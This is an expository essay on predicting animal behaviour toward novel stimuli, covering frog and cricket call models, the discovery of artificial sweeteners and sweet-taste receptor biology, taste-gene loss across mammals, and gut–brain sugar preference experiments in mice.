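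With a resource worth 1 and a cost of 2, half of the choices are hawkish, and the average payoff is 0.25. This could be because half the animals are born hawks, because every animal chooses at random each time, or because each adjusts its aggression to how valuable the resource seems. Counting fights wouldn't distinguish these populations. If people then damage the habitat and the resource's value falls to 0.5, born hawks lose an average of 0.125 per encounter, born doves gain 0.125, and animals that choose at random break even. Animals that adjust play hawk only a quarter of the time and gain an average of 0.1875. If the value instead rises to 1.5, the animals that adjust fight so much more that their average payoff also drops to 0.1875. The same change can therefore help or harm a population depending on how its members decide, which the payoffs don't reveal.

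### Training a network to stand in for a frog

Some cues are too complicated to describe with a single threshold on one scale. The male of the túngara frog, a small Central American species, attracts females with a "whine" that falls from about 900 hertz to 280 in roughly a third of a second. He may add up to seven short bursts, called chucks. Females approach a loudspeaker playing the whine alone but not one playing only chucks, and a whine with chucks attracts them more than a plain one. These facts aren't enough to predict how a female would respond to the call of a related species, or to a synthetic call that no frog has made, because such a call can differ from the familiar one in many ways at once.

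In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) used artificial neural networks to make predictions of this kind. They evolved the networks until the networks could recognise the túngara frog's call, then tested them on many unfamiliar calls. They compared the networks' responses with those of real females, measured by whether the females moved towards the sound. They also varied the networks' evolutionary histories, because they suspected that a frog's biases come partly from recognition mechanisms inherited from ancestral species. If so, a network that had evolved under different demands before evolving to recognise the túngara call might have different biases.

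Networks with different histories became equally good at recognising the túngara call but responded differently to unfamiliar calls. As with the turtle hatchling on the dark beach, but here under controlled conditions, behaviour in a familiar situation was not enough to predict behaviour in a new one. How well a network predicted the females' responses depended on how closely its history resembled the one biologists had inferred for the frog.

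This was a fair test, like the one for caterpillars and foreign plants, because the networks evolved to recognise a call and not to imitate the females. It was not strictly a forecast, since the females' responses were already known. The test also partly answers the complaint that simple networks may have preferences that no animal shares, because Phelps and Ryan compared their networks' preferences with those of a real animal.

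However, the method is fragile because it depends on history. Biologists have to infer the calls of extinct frogs and the preferences of extinct females from living species, and these inferences can be wrong. For example, a well-known hypothesis holds that female túngara frogs liked chucks before any male produced them, and that males evolved chucks to exploit this preference. Ron (2008) disputed the inferred history of that preference. If biologists can get the order of events wrong for the best-studied feature of the call, a network evolved on a reconstructed history may have adapted to events that never happened.

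One way to avoid relying on history is to fit a network directly to the behaviour of living animals. *Critical Song Features for Auditory Pattern Recognition in Crickets* (2013) did this with a large set of experiments in which female crickets heard artificial songs. The networks received a few measurements of each song, two of them describing its short pulses and two the longer chirps that the pulses make up, and learned to predict how strongly females would approach. Researchers trained the networks on part of the data and tested them on the rest. This works without any assumptions about ancestors, and by comparing different sets of measurements the study could also find out which features of a song matter most for the prediction. But the test songs came from the same experiments as the training songs. Good results on them show that a network can fill gaps between songs that females have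 heard, which is easier than predicting the response to a song of a new kind. (Researchers who study neural networks for their own sake run into the same difference.)

Females can also respond to information that a network never receives, such as which other calls are playing. Why Evolution Is True's *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (2015) describes how female túngara frogs' preference between two calls can change when researchers add a decoy. More training would not let a network that scores calls one at a time reproduce this. Its score for a call cannot depend on the other calls, so it always ranks two calls in the same order.

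*Robotic Frogs Help Turn a Boring Mating Call into a Serenade* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013) describes an experiment with a robotic frog in which two mistimed signals, neither of which improved a call by itself, together made it as attractive as a normal one. The announcement calls the result "rather bizarre" and suggests that the frogs may have evolved to extract meaning from noise. Anyone who had added up the separate effects of the two signals would have predicted that combining them would do nothing.

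### Outside the range that selection tested

All of these procedures give an answer for any input, including one far from anything the ancestors met, and nothing in the answer shows that it has become less reliable. A calculation with the signal detection rule shows how large the error can be. Suppose that good mates have an average size of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and poor mates have an average size of 8. A forecaster is unsure whether the standard deviation for poor mates is also 1 or is 1.5. If sizes are normally distributed, the likelihood ratios are as follows.

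| Size | Ratio if poor mates vary by 1 | Ratio if poor mates vary by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1,200,000 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 1.25, an animal following either column rejects a mate of size 8 and accepts one of size 10. It accepts a mate of size 16 if its rule assumes that good and poor mates vary equally in size, because bigger is then always better, but rejects it if the rule assumes that poor mates vary more, because a mate that large is then almost certainly poor. Its ancestors practically never met anything of size 16, so neither selection nor observations of ordinary matings can determine which rule the animal follows.

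Biologists call a preference "open-ended" if it keeps growing as the signal increases. Such a preference would make an animal vulnerable to any exaggerated imitation of the signal. Whether a real animal has one depends on its nervous system. In *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, Endler and Basolo (1998) point out that nervous systems keep evolving as environments change and that populations of a species differ in their sensory properties. A preference measured in one population may therefore poorly predict how another will respond to the same new option.

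It also isn't obvious when a new thing falls outside the tested range, because it may do so for one cue but not another. The beer bottles that attracted male jewel beetles also had small bumps around the base, and males judge females by bumpy texture as well as size and colour. Robertson and Blumstein recount that when the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males went back to females. Someone who had described the bottles only by size and colour would have expected the new ones to be just as attractive. Robertson and Blumstein advise conservationists to start by mapping what a species can perceive, because people and their instruments may be unable to detect the cue that matters.

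The first step of sensor weighting has an advantage here. The pigment in an eye absorbs light of a given wavelength in the same way whether it comes from a lamp or the sky, so the physics behind $R$ still holds for a lamp that no ancestor saw. The step from $R$ to behaviour is less secure, because a street lamp may be close by and much brighter than anything else at night. Signal detection has no such physical basis. If neither good nor bad things ever gave off a cue, the likelihood ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The animal will still do something, but knowing what selection favoured doesn't help predict what. A network's response to a strange call depends on its own wiring and training, and will match the frog's response only as far as these resemble the frog's.

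A forecaster can find out how serious the problem is by building several models that fit the known behaviour equally well and testing them all on the new option. If their predictions agree, the forecast doesn't depend on which model is right, though they could all share a mistake. If they disagree, the forecaster will learn more from an experiment at the point of disagreement than from any number of further observations within the ordinary range. Mann, Erregger and colleagues (2025) studied a cricket whose males sing about one pulse every 8.6 milliseconds. They played females artificial songs with many other combinations of pulse and pause, and found that females also responded to songs with twice the normal period. Only one of three minimal models of how the cricket recognises its song explained this.

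## Could the taste for artificial sweeteners have been foreseen?

Artificial sweeteners are a good case for comparing forecasts made with and without knowledge of the mechanism, because the dates are well documented. Chemists found the best-known sweeteners between 1879 and 1976, but biologists didn't identify the receptor that detects them until 2001. There was never much doubt that people like sweet things, so the hard part is predicting which substances taste sweet.

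### Sweeteners found by accident

In an 1888 interview titled *Saccharine*, Fahlberg described how he discovered the sweetener. He had been studying compounds made from coal tar, and when his bread tasted sweet he assumed it was cake. Then his napkin tasted even sweeter, and his water tasted like syrup where his fingers had touched the goblet. He tasted his thumb, ran back to the laboratory and tasted the contents of every beaker and dish on the table, one of which held impure saccharin. Although he had done the chemistry himself, he could identify the sweet compound only by tasting everything.

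Chemists found the later sweeteners in much the same way. Michael Sveda, a student at the University of Illinois who was working on drugs against fever, discovered cyclamate in 1937 when a cigarette he had put down on the bench tasted sweet. James Schlatter was working on a drug for stomach ulcers in 1965 when he got some aspartame on his finger and put it to his mouth, according to *The Safety Profile of Aspartame*. By the usual account, sucralose followed in 1976, when Shashikant Phadnis, a young chemist in London, misheard a colleague's request to test a compound as a request to taste it. Retelling has probably embellished these stories, but in none of them was the chemist trying to make something sweet.

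Comparing the new compounds with familiar ones would not have helped much either. Aspartame consists of two amino acids joined together, with a small methyl group on the end. One, phenylalanine, is bitter in its natural form, and the other, aspartic acid, is savoury, so predicting aspartame's taste from its parts would have given the wrong answer. Sucralose looks easier to predict, because it is ordinary sugar with chlorine in place of three of its oxygen–hydrogen groups. A chemist might have guessed that it would taste like sugar, but probably not that it would be 600 times as sweet. Even guessing that it would taste like sugar would have been risky, because another chlorinated sugar derivative suppresses sweet taste in animals, according to the review *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026).

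### Working backwards from sweet molecules

Before anyone had found the receptor, some chemists made forecasts by comparing known sweet substances and asking what kind of receptor could respond to all of them. In 1967 Robert Shallenberger and Terry Acree, food chemists at Cornell University, proposed that every sweet molecule has two particular groups of atoms about 3 ångströms (three ten-millionths of a millimetre) apart. One group has a hydrogen atom to share and the other can accept one. The receptor would have a matching pair, so two weak bonds, called hydrogen bonds, would hold the molecule in place.

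Saccharin fits the rule because it has a suitable hydrogen on its nitrogen atom and suitable oxygens nearby. Replacing that hydrogen with a methyl group removes the sweetness, as the rule implies.

Many molecules that are not sweet also fit the rule. Amino acids have both groups, and nearly all of them exist in two mirror-image forms, D and L, with identical distances between their atoms. The D-forms of tryptophan, phenylalanine and leucine are sweet, but the L-forms, which are found in proteins, are not. Shallenberger and Acree had to add a barrier to their imagined receptor to keep the L-forms out, and in 1972 Lemont Kier added a third point of contact for an oily part of the molecule. The original rule was useful for ruling compounds out, but many of the compounds it allowed would have been bitter or tasteless.

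Claude Nofre and Jean-Marie Tinti took the approach much further. They eventually modeled the receptor with eight points of contact and reasoned that a molecule would be sweeter the more of them it bound to. They attached an oily side chain to aspartame, which is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, and obtained neotame, which is about 11,000 times as sweet as sugar. Another compound from this work, lugduname, is about 230,000 times as sweet as sugar, and Cornut and colleagues call it the sweetest compound known.

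These cases come close to strict forecasts, because the chemists had a stated reason to expect intense sweetness before they tasted anything. Papers and patents record successful compounds much more thoroughly than failed ones, so the method's hit rate is unknown. The method also needed known sweet molecules to start from, and people had found those by accident.

### One receptor with several binding sites

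In 1999 biologists identified two proteins in taste cells that looked like receptors. *Taste Perception* recounts that early in 2001 four groups linked a third protein to a stretch of mouse DNA that determines how well mice detect saccharin. Later that year Nelson, Hoon and colleagues (2001), in *Mammalian Sweet Taste Receptors*, identified the sweet receptor as a combination of this third protein with one of the first two. So saccharin helped biologists find the receptor, 122 years after Fahlberg noticed its sweetness at supper. A forecaster would have needed to know about the receptor first to predict from it that saccharin would taste sweet.

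The two proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, sit side by side in the membrane of a taste cell. Each has a large outer part with two lobes that can close like a Venus flytrap, a stiff connecting piece, and a bundle of seven helices that passes through the membrane. When something sweet binds, the receptor changes shape and starts a signal inside the cell.

Researchers usually study the receptor by putting its genes into cultured human kidney cells, along with a dye that lights up when the receptor is active. Winnig, Bufe and Meyerhof (2005), in *Valine 738 and lysine 735 in the fifth transmembrane domain of rTas1r3*, used such cells to compare the human and rat receptors. The human receptor responded to all six sweet substances they tried. The rat receptor responded to sucrose (table sugar), stevioside from the stevia plant and saccharin, though it was about seven times less sensitive to saccharin.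 It did not respond to aspartame, cyclamate or NHDC, a sweetener made from a compound in citrus peel. Living rats likewise show little interest in aspartame.

They then combined receptor parts from the two species. Human TAS1R2 paired with rat TAS1R3 responded to aspartame but not to cyclamate or NHDC. Rat TAS1R2 paired with human TAS1R3 responded weakly to cyclamate and NHDC, but not to aspartame or even sucrose. Evidently, different sweeteners depend on different parts of the receptor. Other experiments have traced the effect of cyclamate and NHDC to the helices of TAS1R3, and that of brazzein, an intensely sweet plant protein, to its connecting piece.

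Chemists who built the older models looked for one set of contact points common to all sweet molecules. This search was partly misguided, because cyclamate can taste sweet without fitting the site where aspartame binds. The models worked best for families of compounds that share a site, such as aspartame and the compounds derived from it.

Once researchers had identified the receptor, they could make much finer predictions. Lactisole, a compound found in coffee beans, blocks sweetness in humans but not in rats. The helices of human and rat TAS1R3 differ at 75 amino acids. Winnig and colleagues excluded 27 that also differ between rats and mice, because lactisole affects neither animal, and then chose the 17 that a molecule outside the cell could most plausibly reach. They put the human versions of these into the rat protein in seven batches. One batch made the rat receptor sensitive to lactisole.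 A single amino acid from that batch was enough to produce this effect, but a second was needed to match human sensitivity.

The researchers had picked the right candidates but were only partly right about why these mattered. They had looked for amino acids that lactisole touches. The crucial one probably doesn't touch lactisole and, in the rat's version, gets in the way of lactisole's binding site.

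The sweetness of some substances is hard to predict even with this knowledge. People find heavy water sweet, although it differs from ordinary water only in containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. The two molecules have practically the same shape, so a model based on how well a molecule fits the receptor would not predict the difference in taste. Lactisole, which blocks the sweet receptor, suppresses the sweetness of heavy water, which suggests that heavy water acts through that receptor.

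### What the 2025 structures allow chemists to predict

Nobody had seen the whole receptor until 2025, when three groups published structures of it. They used cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze many copies of a protein and combine thousands of images. *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the receptor empty, bound to sucralose, and bound to advantame, a relative of aspartame about 20,000 times as sweet as sugar.

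Sucralose curls into a U between the two lobes of TAS1R2, and advantame lies bent across the same cleft. They are chemically very different, yet they bond with three of the same amino acids, and both reduce the angle between the lobes from 112 degrees to 103. Hydrogen bonds are important at this site, as Shallenberger and Acree proposed, and there are many more than two points of contact, as Nofre and Tinti proposed.

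The sweet receptor's next movement would have surprised anyone who reasoned from related receptors. In those receptors, the lower lobes of the two proteins come together on activation. In the sweet receptor they start out packed together, and a loop of TAS1R2 then pushes them about 5 ångströms apart. Wang and colleagues tested the loop's importance by changing its amino acids. One change raised the concentration of sweetener needed for half the maximum response from 1.2 to 17.1 micromolar. A different change at the same position raised it only to 1.8, so the effect depends on which amino acid is substituted. The other two groups did not see the separated state, perhaps because they had prepared the receptor differently.

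Chemists can use such a structure to fit a proposed molecule into the cleft on a computer before they make it. This should work best for close relatives of sucralose and advantame. Wang and colleagues also forecast that sweeteners which keep the receptor in its separated state for longer may taste sweeter.

The structures cover only some kinds of sweetener and some of the receptor's shapes, as Cornut and colleagues point out. Earlier experiments indicated that sugars also bind to the outer part of TAS1R3, but the structures show nothing bound there. Either the earlier work was mistaken, or the binding is too brief or too rare to show up in the images.

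A molecule's structure also doesn't directly reveal how sweet it will taste. The responses of cells are a better guide. In *A receptor-based assay to study the sweet and bitter tastes of sweeteners*, Belloir, Jeannin and colleagues (2024) measured how much of each sweetener it takes to produce half the maximum response. Dividing the figure for sucrose by the figure for a sweetener, and correcting for molecular weight, gives an estimate of sweetness without anyone having to taste it.

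| Sweetener | Sweetness relative to sugar, estimated from cells | Sweetness relative to sugar, according to tasters |
|---|---|---|
| Neotame | 46,000 | 10,000 |
| Mogroside V (from monk fruit) | 1,300 | 500 |
| Sucralose | 1,300 | 600 |
| Acesulfame potassium | 480 | 200 |
| Thaumatin (a plant protein) | 150 | 1,600 |
| Erythritol | 6 | 0.9 |
| Allulose | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The estimates are crude, but all are within a factor of about ten of what tasters report, over a range in which the sweetest substance is thousands of times as sweet as the weakest. Most are too high. Part of the reason may be the sucrose figure, which Belloir and colleagues warn may be inflated because strong sugar solutions also disturbed cells that had no receptor. If the true figure were half as large, the estimates for mogroside V, sucralose and acesulfame would all be close to what tasters report. The clear failure is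 thaumatin, whose sweetness anyone relying on the cells would have greatly underestimated.

The same cells can be used to study mixtures. Manufacturers often blend sweeteners because some pairs show synergy, meaning they are sweeter together than their separate effects would suggest. Five of six blends tested on the cells showed synergy, and tasters had already reported it for three of them. The sixth blend, rebaudioside M and mogroside V, showed none, probably because both bind at the same sites. These results would be expected if synergy comes from two substances acting on different parts of one receptor. The two new synergies are predictions that tasters can test.

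Even a perfect understanding of the sweet receptor would not be enough to predict whether people like a sweetener, because some sweeteners also activate bitter receptors. Humans have 25 kinds of bitter receptor, and saccharin activates two of them. *Aspartame—True or False?* reports that saccharin gradually lost favour because of its bitter aftertaste. Sucralose activates bitter receptors too, but only at concentrations far above those at which it tastes sweet. Cyclamate blocks the bitter receptors that saccharin activates, and saccharin blocks one that cyclamate activates, so a mixture can be less bitter than either alone.

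### Giving mice a taste they never had

The most impressive predictions came from changing the mechanism and watching the behaviour change with it. Zhao and colleagues (2003), in *The receptors for mammalian sweet and umami taste*, first bred mice without one or other of the receptor's proteins and found that sweet taste depended on them. (Later work qualifies this a little. Such mice still respond somewhat to sugars that contain glucose, so they must have another way of detecting it.)

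They then gave other mice the human version of TAS1R2, and these mice acquired human-like preferences among sweeteners. The cell experiments allow a more exact prediction. A mouse with human TAS1R2 and its own TAS1R3 has a mixed receptor much like the one Winnig and colleagues built from human and rat parts. The mouse should therefore start to like aspartame, which acts on TAS1R2, but not cyclamate, which needs human TAS1R3.

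Zhao and colleagues put an opioid receptor, which has nothing to do with taste, into the sweet-sensing cells of mice. They used a receptor modified so that a synthetic opiate would activate it but the body's own opioids would not. The engineered mice were strongly attracted to water containing this opiate, which ordinary mice ignore.

The mice drank the opiate because sweet-sensing cells make a mouse drink no matter what activates them. No resemblance between the opiate and sugar can explain the result, and nothing in the ancestry of mice could have prepared them for it. Two years later, members of the same team put a receptor for a bitter substance into sweet-sensing cells, and the mice were attracted to that substance.

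The published record doesn't include a dated prediction that preceded these results, so they fall short of the strictest standard for a forecast. But the experiments make little sense unless the researchers had the prediction in mind, and the mice could easily have proved it wrong by ignoring the opiate, or by finding it strange and avoiding it. The result also shows that a forecaster needs to know whether a substance activates the sweet-sensing cells. If it does, the forecaster can predict the mouse's first response, at least until the substance reaches the gut.

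### Predicting the tastes of other species

Genes offer a quicker way to predict taste, because a forecaster can read an animal's DNA without observing the animal. Cats were the first success. People already knew that cats are indifferent to sugar, and recordings from their tongue nerves showed no response to it. But cats can taste amino acids, and the receptor for those also uses TAS1R3. In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) therefore reasoned that TAS1R3 must be working and that the fault must lie in TAS1R2.

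The cat's gene for TAS1R2 lacks a stretch of 247 letters, so the instructions for the protein break off early. Li and colleagues found no sign that taste cells use the gene. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion. This explanation of why cats ignore sugar came after the behavior was known, but it correctly predicted which of the two genes would be broken.

Jiang and colleagues (2012) reversed the order by examining the gene before testing the animals' preferences. They read the gene in twelve other species from the same branch of mammals, the Carnivora, and found it broken in seven, with different damage in different species. They then offered sweet solutions to two of the species. The Asian small-clawed otter, whose gene is broken, showed no preference for them, while the spectacled bear, whose gene is intact, preferred them. Two species are a small test, and an otter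 and a bear differ in many other ways, but the condition of the gene correctly predicted both results.

Diet would have been a worse guide. Khan's *Many meat-eating mammals lack sweet tooth, study finds* (2012) reports that Gary Beauchamp, one of the researchers, was not sure what to expect when the work began, and The Local's *Meat-eating animals lose taste for sweets* (2012) quotes him as calling the repeated loss "quite unexpected". Neuroscience News' *Extensive Taste Loss in Mammals* notes that some of the species with intact genes eat only meat. In a much larger survey, *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) found that 63 of 117 carnivorous mammals lack a working TAS1R2, so a prediction that all of them had lost it would have been wrong for nearly half. Diet is also a poor guide to the giant panda's taste for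 sugar. The panda lives almost entirely on bamboo, which is not very sweet, but its gene is intact, and pandas in one experiment drank a litre of sugar solution in five minutes.

Predictions from diet improve with finer categories. Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, separated animals that eat land vertebrates, fish, molluscs or insects, and noted which ones swallow their food whole and so may hardly taste it. From this, they expected 32 species of Carnivora to have lost the sweet receptor and 11 to have kept it. These predictions were right for 27 of the 32 and all 11, or 38 of 43 species in total. The species are not independent, though, because the 27 losses come from only 11 evolutionary events. The five exceptions may still be on their way to losing the receptor, since a useless gene breaks only when a chance mutation hits it.

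Similar reasoning works less well for bitter taste. Cats still have bitter receptors, although an animal that eats no plants might be expected to lose them, since plants contain many bitter poisons. Lei, Ravoninjohary and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* and found 12 intact bitter receptor genes in cats, compared with 15 in dogs and 16 in giant pandas. At least seven of the cat's receptors work. They may help cats detect bitter substances in prey, or they may have other functions elsewhere in the body.

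### Where the genes mislead

Someone predicting from the red panda's DNA alone would have wrongly concluded that it cannot taste sweet things. Its gene for TAS1R3 contains one extra letter, which shifts the reading of everything after it and normally ruins a protein. But the extra letter is close to the end of the gene, so most of the protein is probably unaffected. Because red pandas do taste sweet things, Wolsan and Sato concluded that an extra letter at the same place is also harmless in two species of badger and one of skunk.

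In 2009 a team that included several of the researchers who had found the cat's broken gene reported that red pandas prefer aspartame to plain water. Biologists had thought that only humans, apes and Old World monkeys could taste it, and they had no reason to expect otherwise from the red panda's relatives or diet.

Predictions based on intact genes can also be wrong. Jiao, Xie and colleagues examined 34 species of bat in *Loss of sweet taste despite the conservation of sweet receptor genes*. All except the common vampire bat had a complete gene for TAS1R2, and the gene was as well preserved in insect-eaters as in fruit-eaters, which would suggest that both groups like sugar. Fruit bats did prefer weak sugar solutions to water, but the insect-eating *Myotis ricketti* ate sugared insects no more readily than plain ones and avoided them at the highest concentration of fructose.

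Its taste cells do use both genes, so the fault had to be in the receptor itself. In cultured cells, the receptors of four insect-eating species responded to none of the three common sugars tested, but they did respond to NHDC, an artificial sweetener. If the living bat's taste cells behave the same way, *Myotis ricketti* should like NHDC but be indifferent to sugar, a prediction that would be easy to write down and test.

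Wolsan and Sato doubt that these bats have lost their sweet taste. They think the receptor still works and the experimenters offered the wrong sugars. Nobody had tested the bats with trehalose, the main sugar in insect blood. They also point out that seals and their relatives picked up two to seven disabling mutations in the receptor's gene within about 20 million years of losing the receptor, whereas the bats' gene has stayed intact for 20 to 50 million years. That is hard to explain if the gene does nothing. The objection seems strong, although the gene might also survive because other tissues need it.

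The cell experiments sometimes failed too. The receptors of two fruit bats did not respond to glucose at 100 millimolar, but living fruit bats of a closely related species preferred water with about half that much glucose. The receptors of two American fruit bats responded to none of the three sugars, although fruit is rich in them. Either these animals detect sugar in some other way, or a receptor in a kidney cell doesn't always behave as it does on a tongue.

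Hummingbirds can taste sugar and live largely on nectar, even though the ancestors of all living birds lost the sweet-receptor gene TAS1R2. Someone who looked only at the sweet receptor would wrongly predict that no bird can taste sugar. In *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids*, Wolsan and Sato (2025) note that the amino-acid receptor, TAS1R1 with TAS1R3, evolved to detect sugar in the ancestors of hummingbirds, and that songbirds and woodpeckers also sense sweetness through a repurposed version of it. They also report that some South American relatives of the weasel have lost the working amino-acid receptor despite living on meat, and nobody knows whether another receptor has taken over.

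All these mistakes come from treating a gene as if it were the mechanism. A badly broken gene is good evidence that one receptor is missing, but it doesn't rule out others. An intact gene is weaker evidence, because a few changed amino acids can alter what a receptor responds to without obvious damage to the gene.

### What a chemist could have predicted in 1878

By the time Fahlberg discovered saccharin, chemists already knew of sweet substances that were not sugars. Henri Braconnot had isolated the amino acid glycine from gelatin in 1820 and taken it for a kind of sugar because it tasted sweet. Lead acetate, a poison, had long been called "sugar of lead". Clearly, things that were neither sugar nor food could trigger whatever detected sweetness. Chemists were also making many new compounds, so they could at least have foreseen that some would taste sweet and that people would enjoy them.

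Chemists did not foresee the taste of saccharin itself. Nothing in print in 1878 gave them more reason to expect a particular coal tar compound to be sweet than to be bitter or tasteless. The same was true of cyclamate in 1937. Aspartame was discovered two years before Shallenberger and Acree published their rule linking molecular structure to sweetness. Sucralose was discovered nine years after the rule, but too many compounds satisfied the rule for it to single out sucralose.

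Prediction has improved since then, though unevenly. Nofre and Tinti could predict that some modified versions of known sweeteners would be much sweeter than the originals. Before anyone tastes a substance, researchers can now test whether it activates the human receptor and roughly estimate how sweet it will be. But they need a sample to do this, because they measure the receptor's response and predict only how people will respond. A compound unlike any known sweetener might bind at any of several sites or at none, so someone still has to make it and test it on cells or taste it.

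## Why does the taste receptor stop predicting once food is swallowed?

If mice like a drink because it activates the sweet-sensing cells on their tongues, they should like two drinks equally when both activate those cells equally, whatever else the drinks contain. And a mouse whose sweet-sensing cells don't work shouldn't care whether its water contains sugar. Both predictions are roughly right when a mouse first tries the drinks, but they become wrong as it gains experience with them.

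### Mice that cannot taste sugar

Taste cells need a protein called TRPM5 to pass on a sweet signal, and mice without it are "sweet-blind". In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) tested whether such mice could still come to prefer sugar. According to Scitizen's 2008 article of the same name, each mouse had one bottle for 30 minutes a day, with sucrose on one side of the cage one day and water on the other side the next. The mice were indifferent to the sucrose at first but gradually came to prefer it. In a final test both bottles held water, and the mice drank almost exclusively on the side where the sucrose had been, so they must have been relying on memory.

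When the researchers used sucralose instead, normal mice drank it eagerly, but sweet-blind mice ignored it and never developed a preference for it. The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical the brain releases in response to rewards. Dopamine rose in normal mice after either substance, but in sweet-blind mice it rose only after sucrose.

de Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice had learned to prefer calories. But calories are not the only difference between sucrose and sucralose. Digestion splits sucrose into two smaller sugars, glucose and fructose, so the mice might have been responding to one of these and not to the energy it provides.

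### Two equally attractive drinks

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, tested the forecast about equally attractive drinks in normal mice. One bottle held glucose at 600 millimolar (about 108 grams per litre, as sugary as a typical soft drink), and the other held the sweetener acesulfame potassium at 30 millimolar (about 6 grams per litre). Mice new to both drinks drank them at similar rates, although some preferred the sweetener at first. Their choices changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice without the sweet receptor, which got sucrose and a weaker sweetener solution, also came to prefer the sugar.

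Tan and colleagues then tested whether the preference for glucose depends on its calories. They used MDG, a modified form of glucose that the body absorbs but cannot burn for energy. It raised neither blood sugar nor insulin, yet mice came to prefer it to the sweetener. They developed no such preference for fructose, which has as many calories as glucose. Calorie content predicts the wrong result in both cases. A better predictor is whether SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells lining the gut, also carries the substance.

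| Choice against the sweetener | Forecast from sweetness | Forecast from calories | Forecast from SGLT1 | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | No preference | Glucose | Glucose | Glucose |
| MDG | No preference | No preference | MDG | MDG |
| Fructose | No preference | Fructose | No preference | No preference |

### From the gut to the brainstem

Most cells in the gut lining absorb food, but a few are sensors. According to *From Epithelial Sensing to Visceral Pain* (Nowacka, Śniegocki and Ziółkowska, 2026), biologists long thought that these sensor cells communicated only by releasing hormones, which generally act too slowly to explain the fastest responses to food. Biologists later found that some sensor cells, called neuropod cells, connect directly to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut and other organs to the brain.

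The pathway starts when glucose reaches the upper small intestine. SGLT1 carries it into a neuropod cell together with sodium, whose electric charge changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. The cell then releases a chemical signal onto a fibre of the vagus nerve. The fibre carries the signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that passes information on to other brain areas. In *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found that glucose in the intestine also activates the frontal cortex, and that this depends on SGLT1, the vagus nerve and dopamine.

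Tan and colleagues checked several of these steps separately. They infused glucose directly into the intestines of anaesthetised mice and identified about 200 vagal neurons that responded to it. Fewer than 1% of these also responded to the sweetener. A drug that blocks SGLT1 greatly reduced the response to glucose, and cutting the vagus nerve in the neck eliminated the response in the brainstem.

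They also silenced the brainstem neurons that sugar activates in mice, by giving only those neurons a gene for part of the tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from passing on signals. These mice still preferred both glucose and the sweetener to water. But when choosing between the two, they drank nearly equal amounts of each, even in the 48-hour test. With the gut pathway silenced, the forecast from the tongue matched the mice's behavior. Silencing the sensory neurons of the vagus nerve had the same effect, though in only three animals.

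Activating the pathway artificially should therefore make mice prefer a drink without sugar. To test this, Tan and colleagues gave the relevant brainstem neurons a receptor that responds to the drug clozapine. They offered the mice cherry and grape drinks, one with twice as much sweetener as the other. At first, the less sweet drink made up 18% of what the mice drank. After they had spent two days drinking it with clozapine added, its share rose to 61%, while in mice without the added receptor it stayed at about 20%. This resembles the earlier result in which mice drank an opiate because it activated their sweet-sensing cells, but sweetness attracts a mouse immediately, whereas the gut signal changes its preference through experience.

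### Silencing the gut with light

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, ran the test in the gut instead of the brainstem. They bred mice whose neuropod cells contained a protein that silences the cells under green light. Ordinary optical fibres puncture the intestine, so the team made a flexible one, 0.23 millimetres thick, and implanted it in the upper small intestine.

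The mice had already learned to prefer sucrose to sucralose. With the green light on for one minute in every three, sucrose made up 59% of what they drank in an hour, compared with 91% for littermates whose cells did not respond to the light. The mice with responsive cells drank as much in total as before, which suggests that the light had not made them ill. Their preference for sucrose returned in later tests without the light. In another experiment, activating the neuropod cells whenever mice drank sucralose made them drink more of it.

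Tan and colleagues had stopped mice from acquiring a preference, whereas Buchanan and colleagues suppressed one that already existed. The second result is somewhat puzzling, because de Araujo's mice chose the correct side with only water to drink, so memory can guide the choice without any signal from the gut. Buchanan's mice should therefore have remembered, for at least part of an hour, which drink was better. Buchanan and colleagues think the mice could no longer tell the drinks apart. If so, mice either continually check a drink's flavour against the signal from the gut or hardly use the flavour at all. A forecaster would want to know which is right, because it determines how long a preference would last if a manufacturer secretly replaced the sugar in a familiar drink.

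### Where the findings conflict

Animals in several studies still learned to prefer glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm, according to *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021). If the nerve were the only route from gut to brain, the cut should have prevented this learning. The operation removes many kinds of fibre at once, but Berthoud and colleagues suggest that it may have spared the critical ones, that fibres may have grown back, or that the animals may have adapted. These explanations are plausible, but nobody had tested them by checking whether glucose still activated the brainstem in such animals. There may also be another route, since rats learned to prefer a drinking spout paired with glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver, which bypasses the gut lining.

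The result for fructose depends on the animal. The mice in Tan's experiments belonged to a common laboratory strain in which fructose infused into the stomach doesn't produce a preference. In rats and at least one other strain of mouse it does, though a weaker one than glucose produces, so the last row of the table would be wrong for some mice. Nobody knows how fructose produces this preference.

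Galactose, another simple sugar, is a more direct problem for the SGLT1 account. SGLT1 carries it, and it activates the same vagal neurons as glucose, but Berthoud and colleagues report that it is much less effective than glucose at producing a preference. A forecaster who recorded those neurons would have expected the two sugars to be about equally effective. Perhaps a second glucose sensor is involved, or galactose has some unpleasant effect once absorbed.

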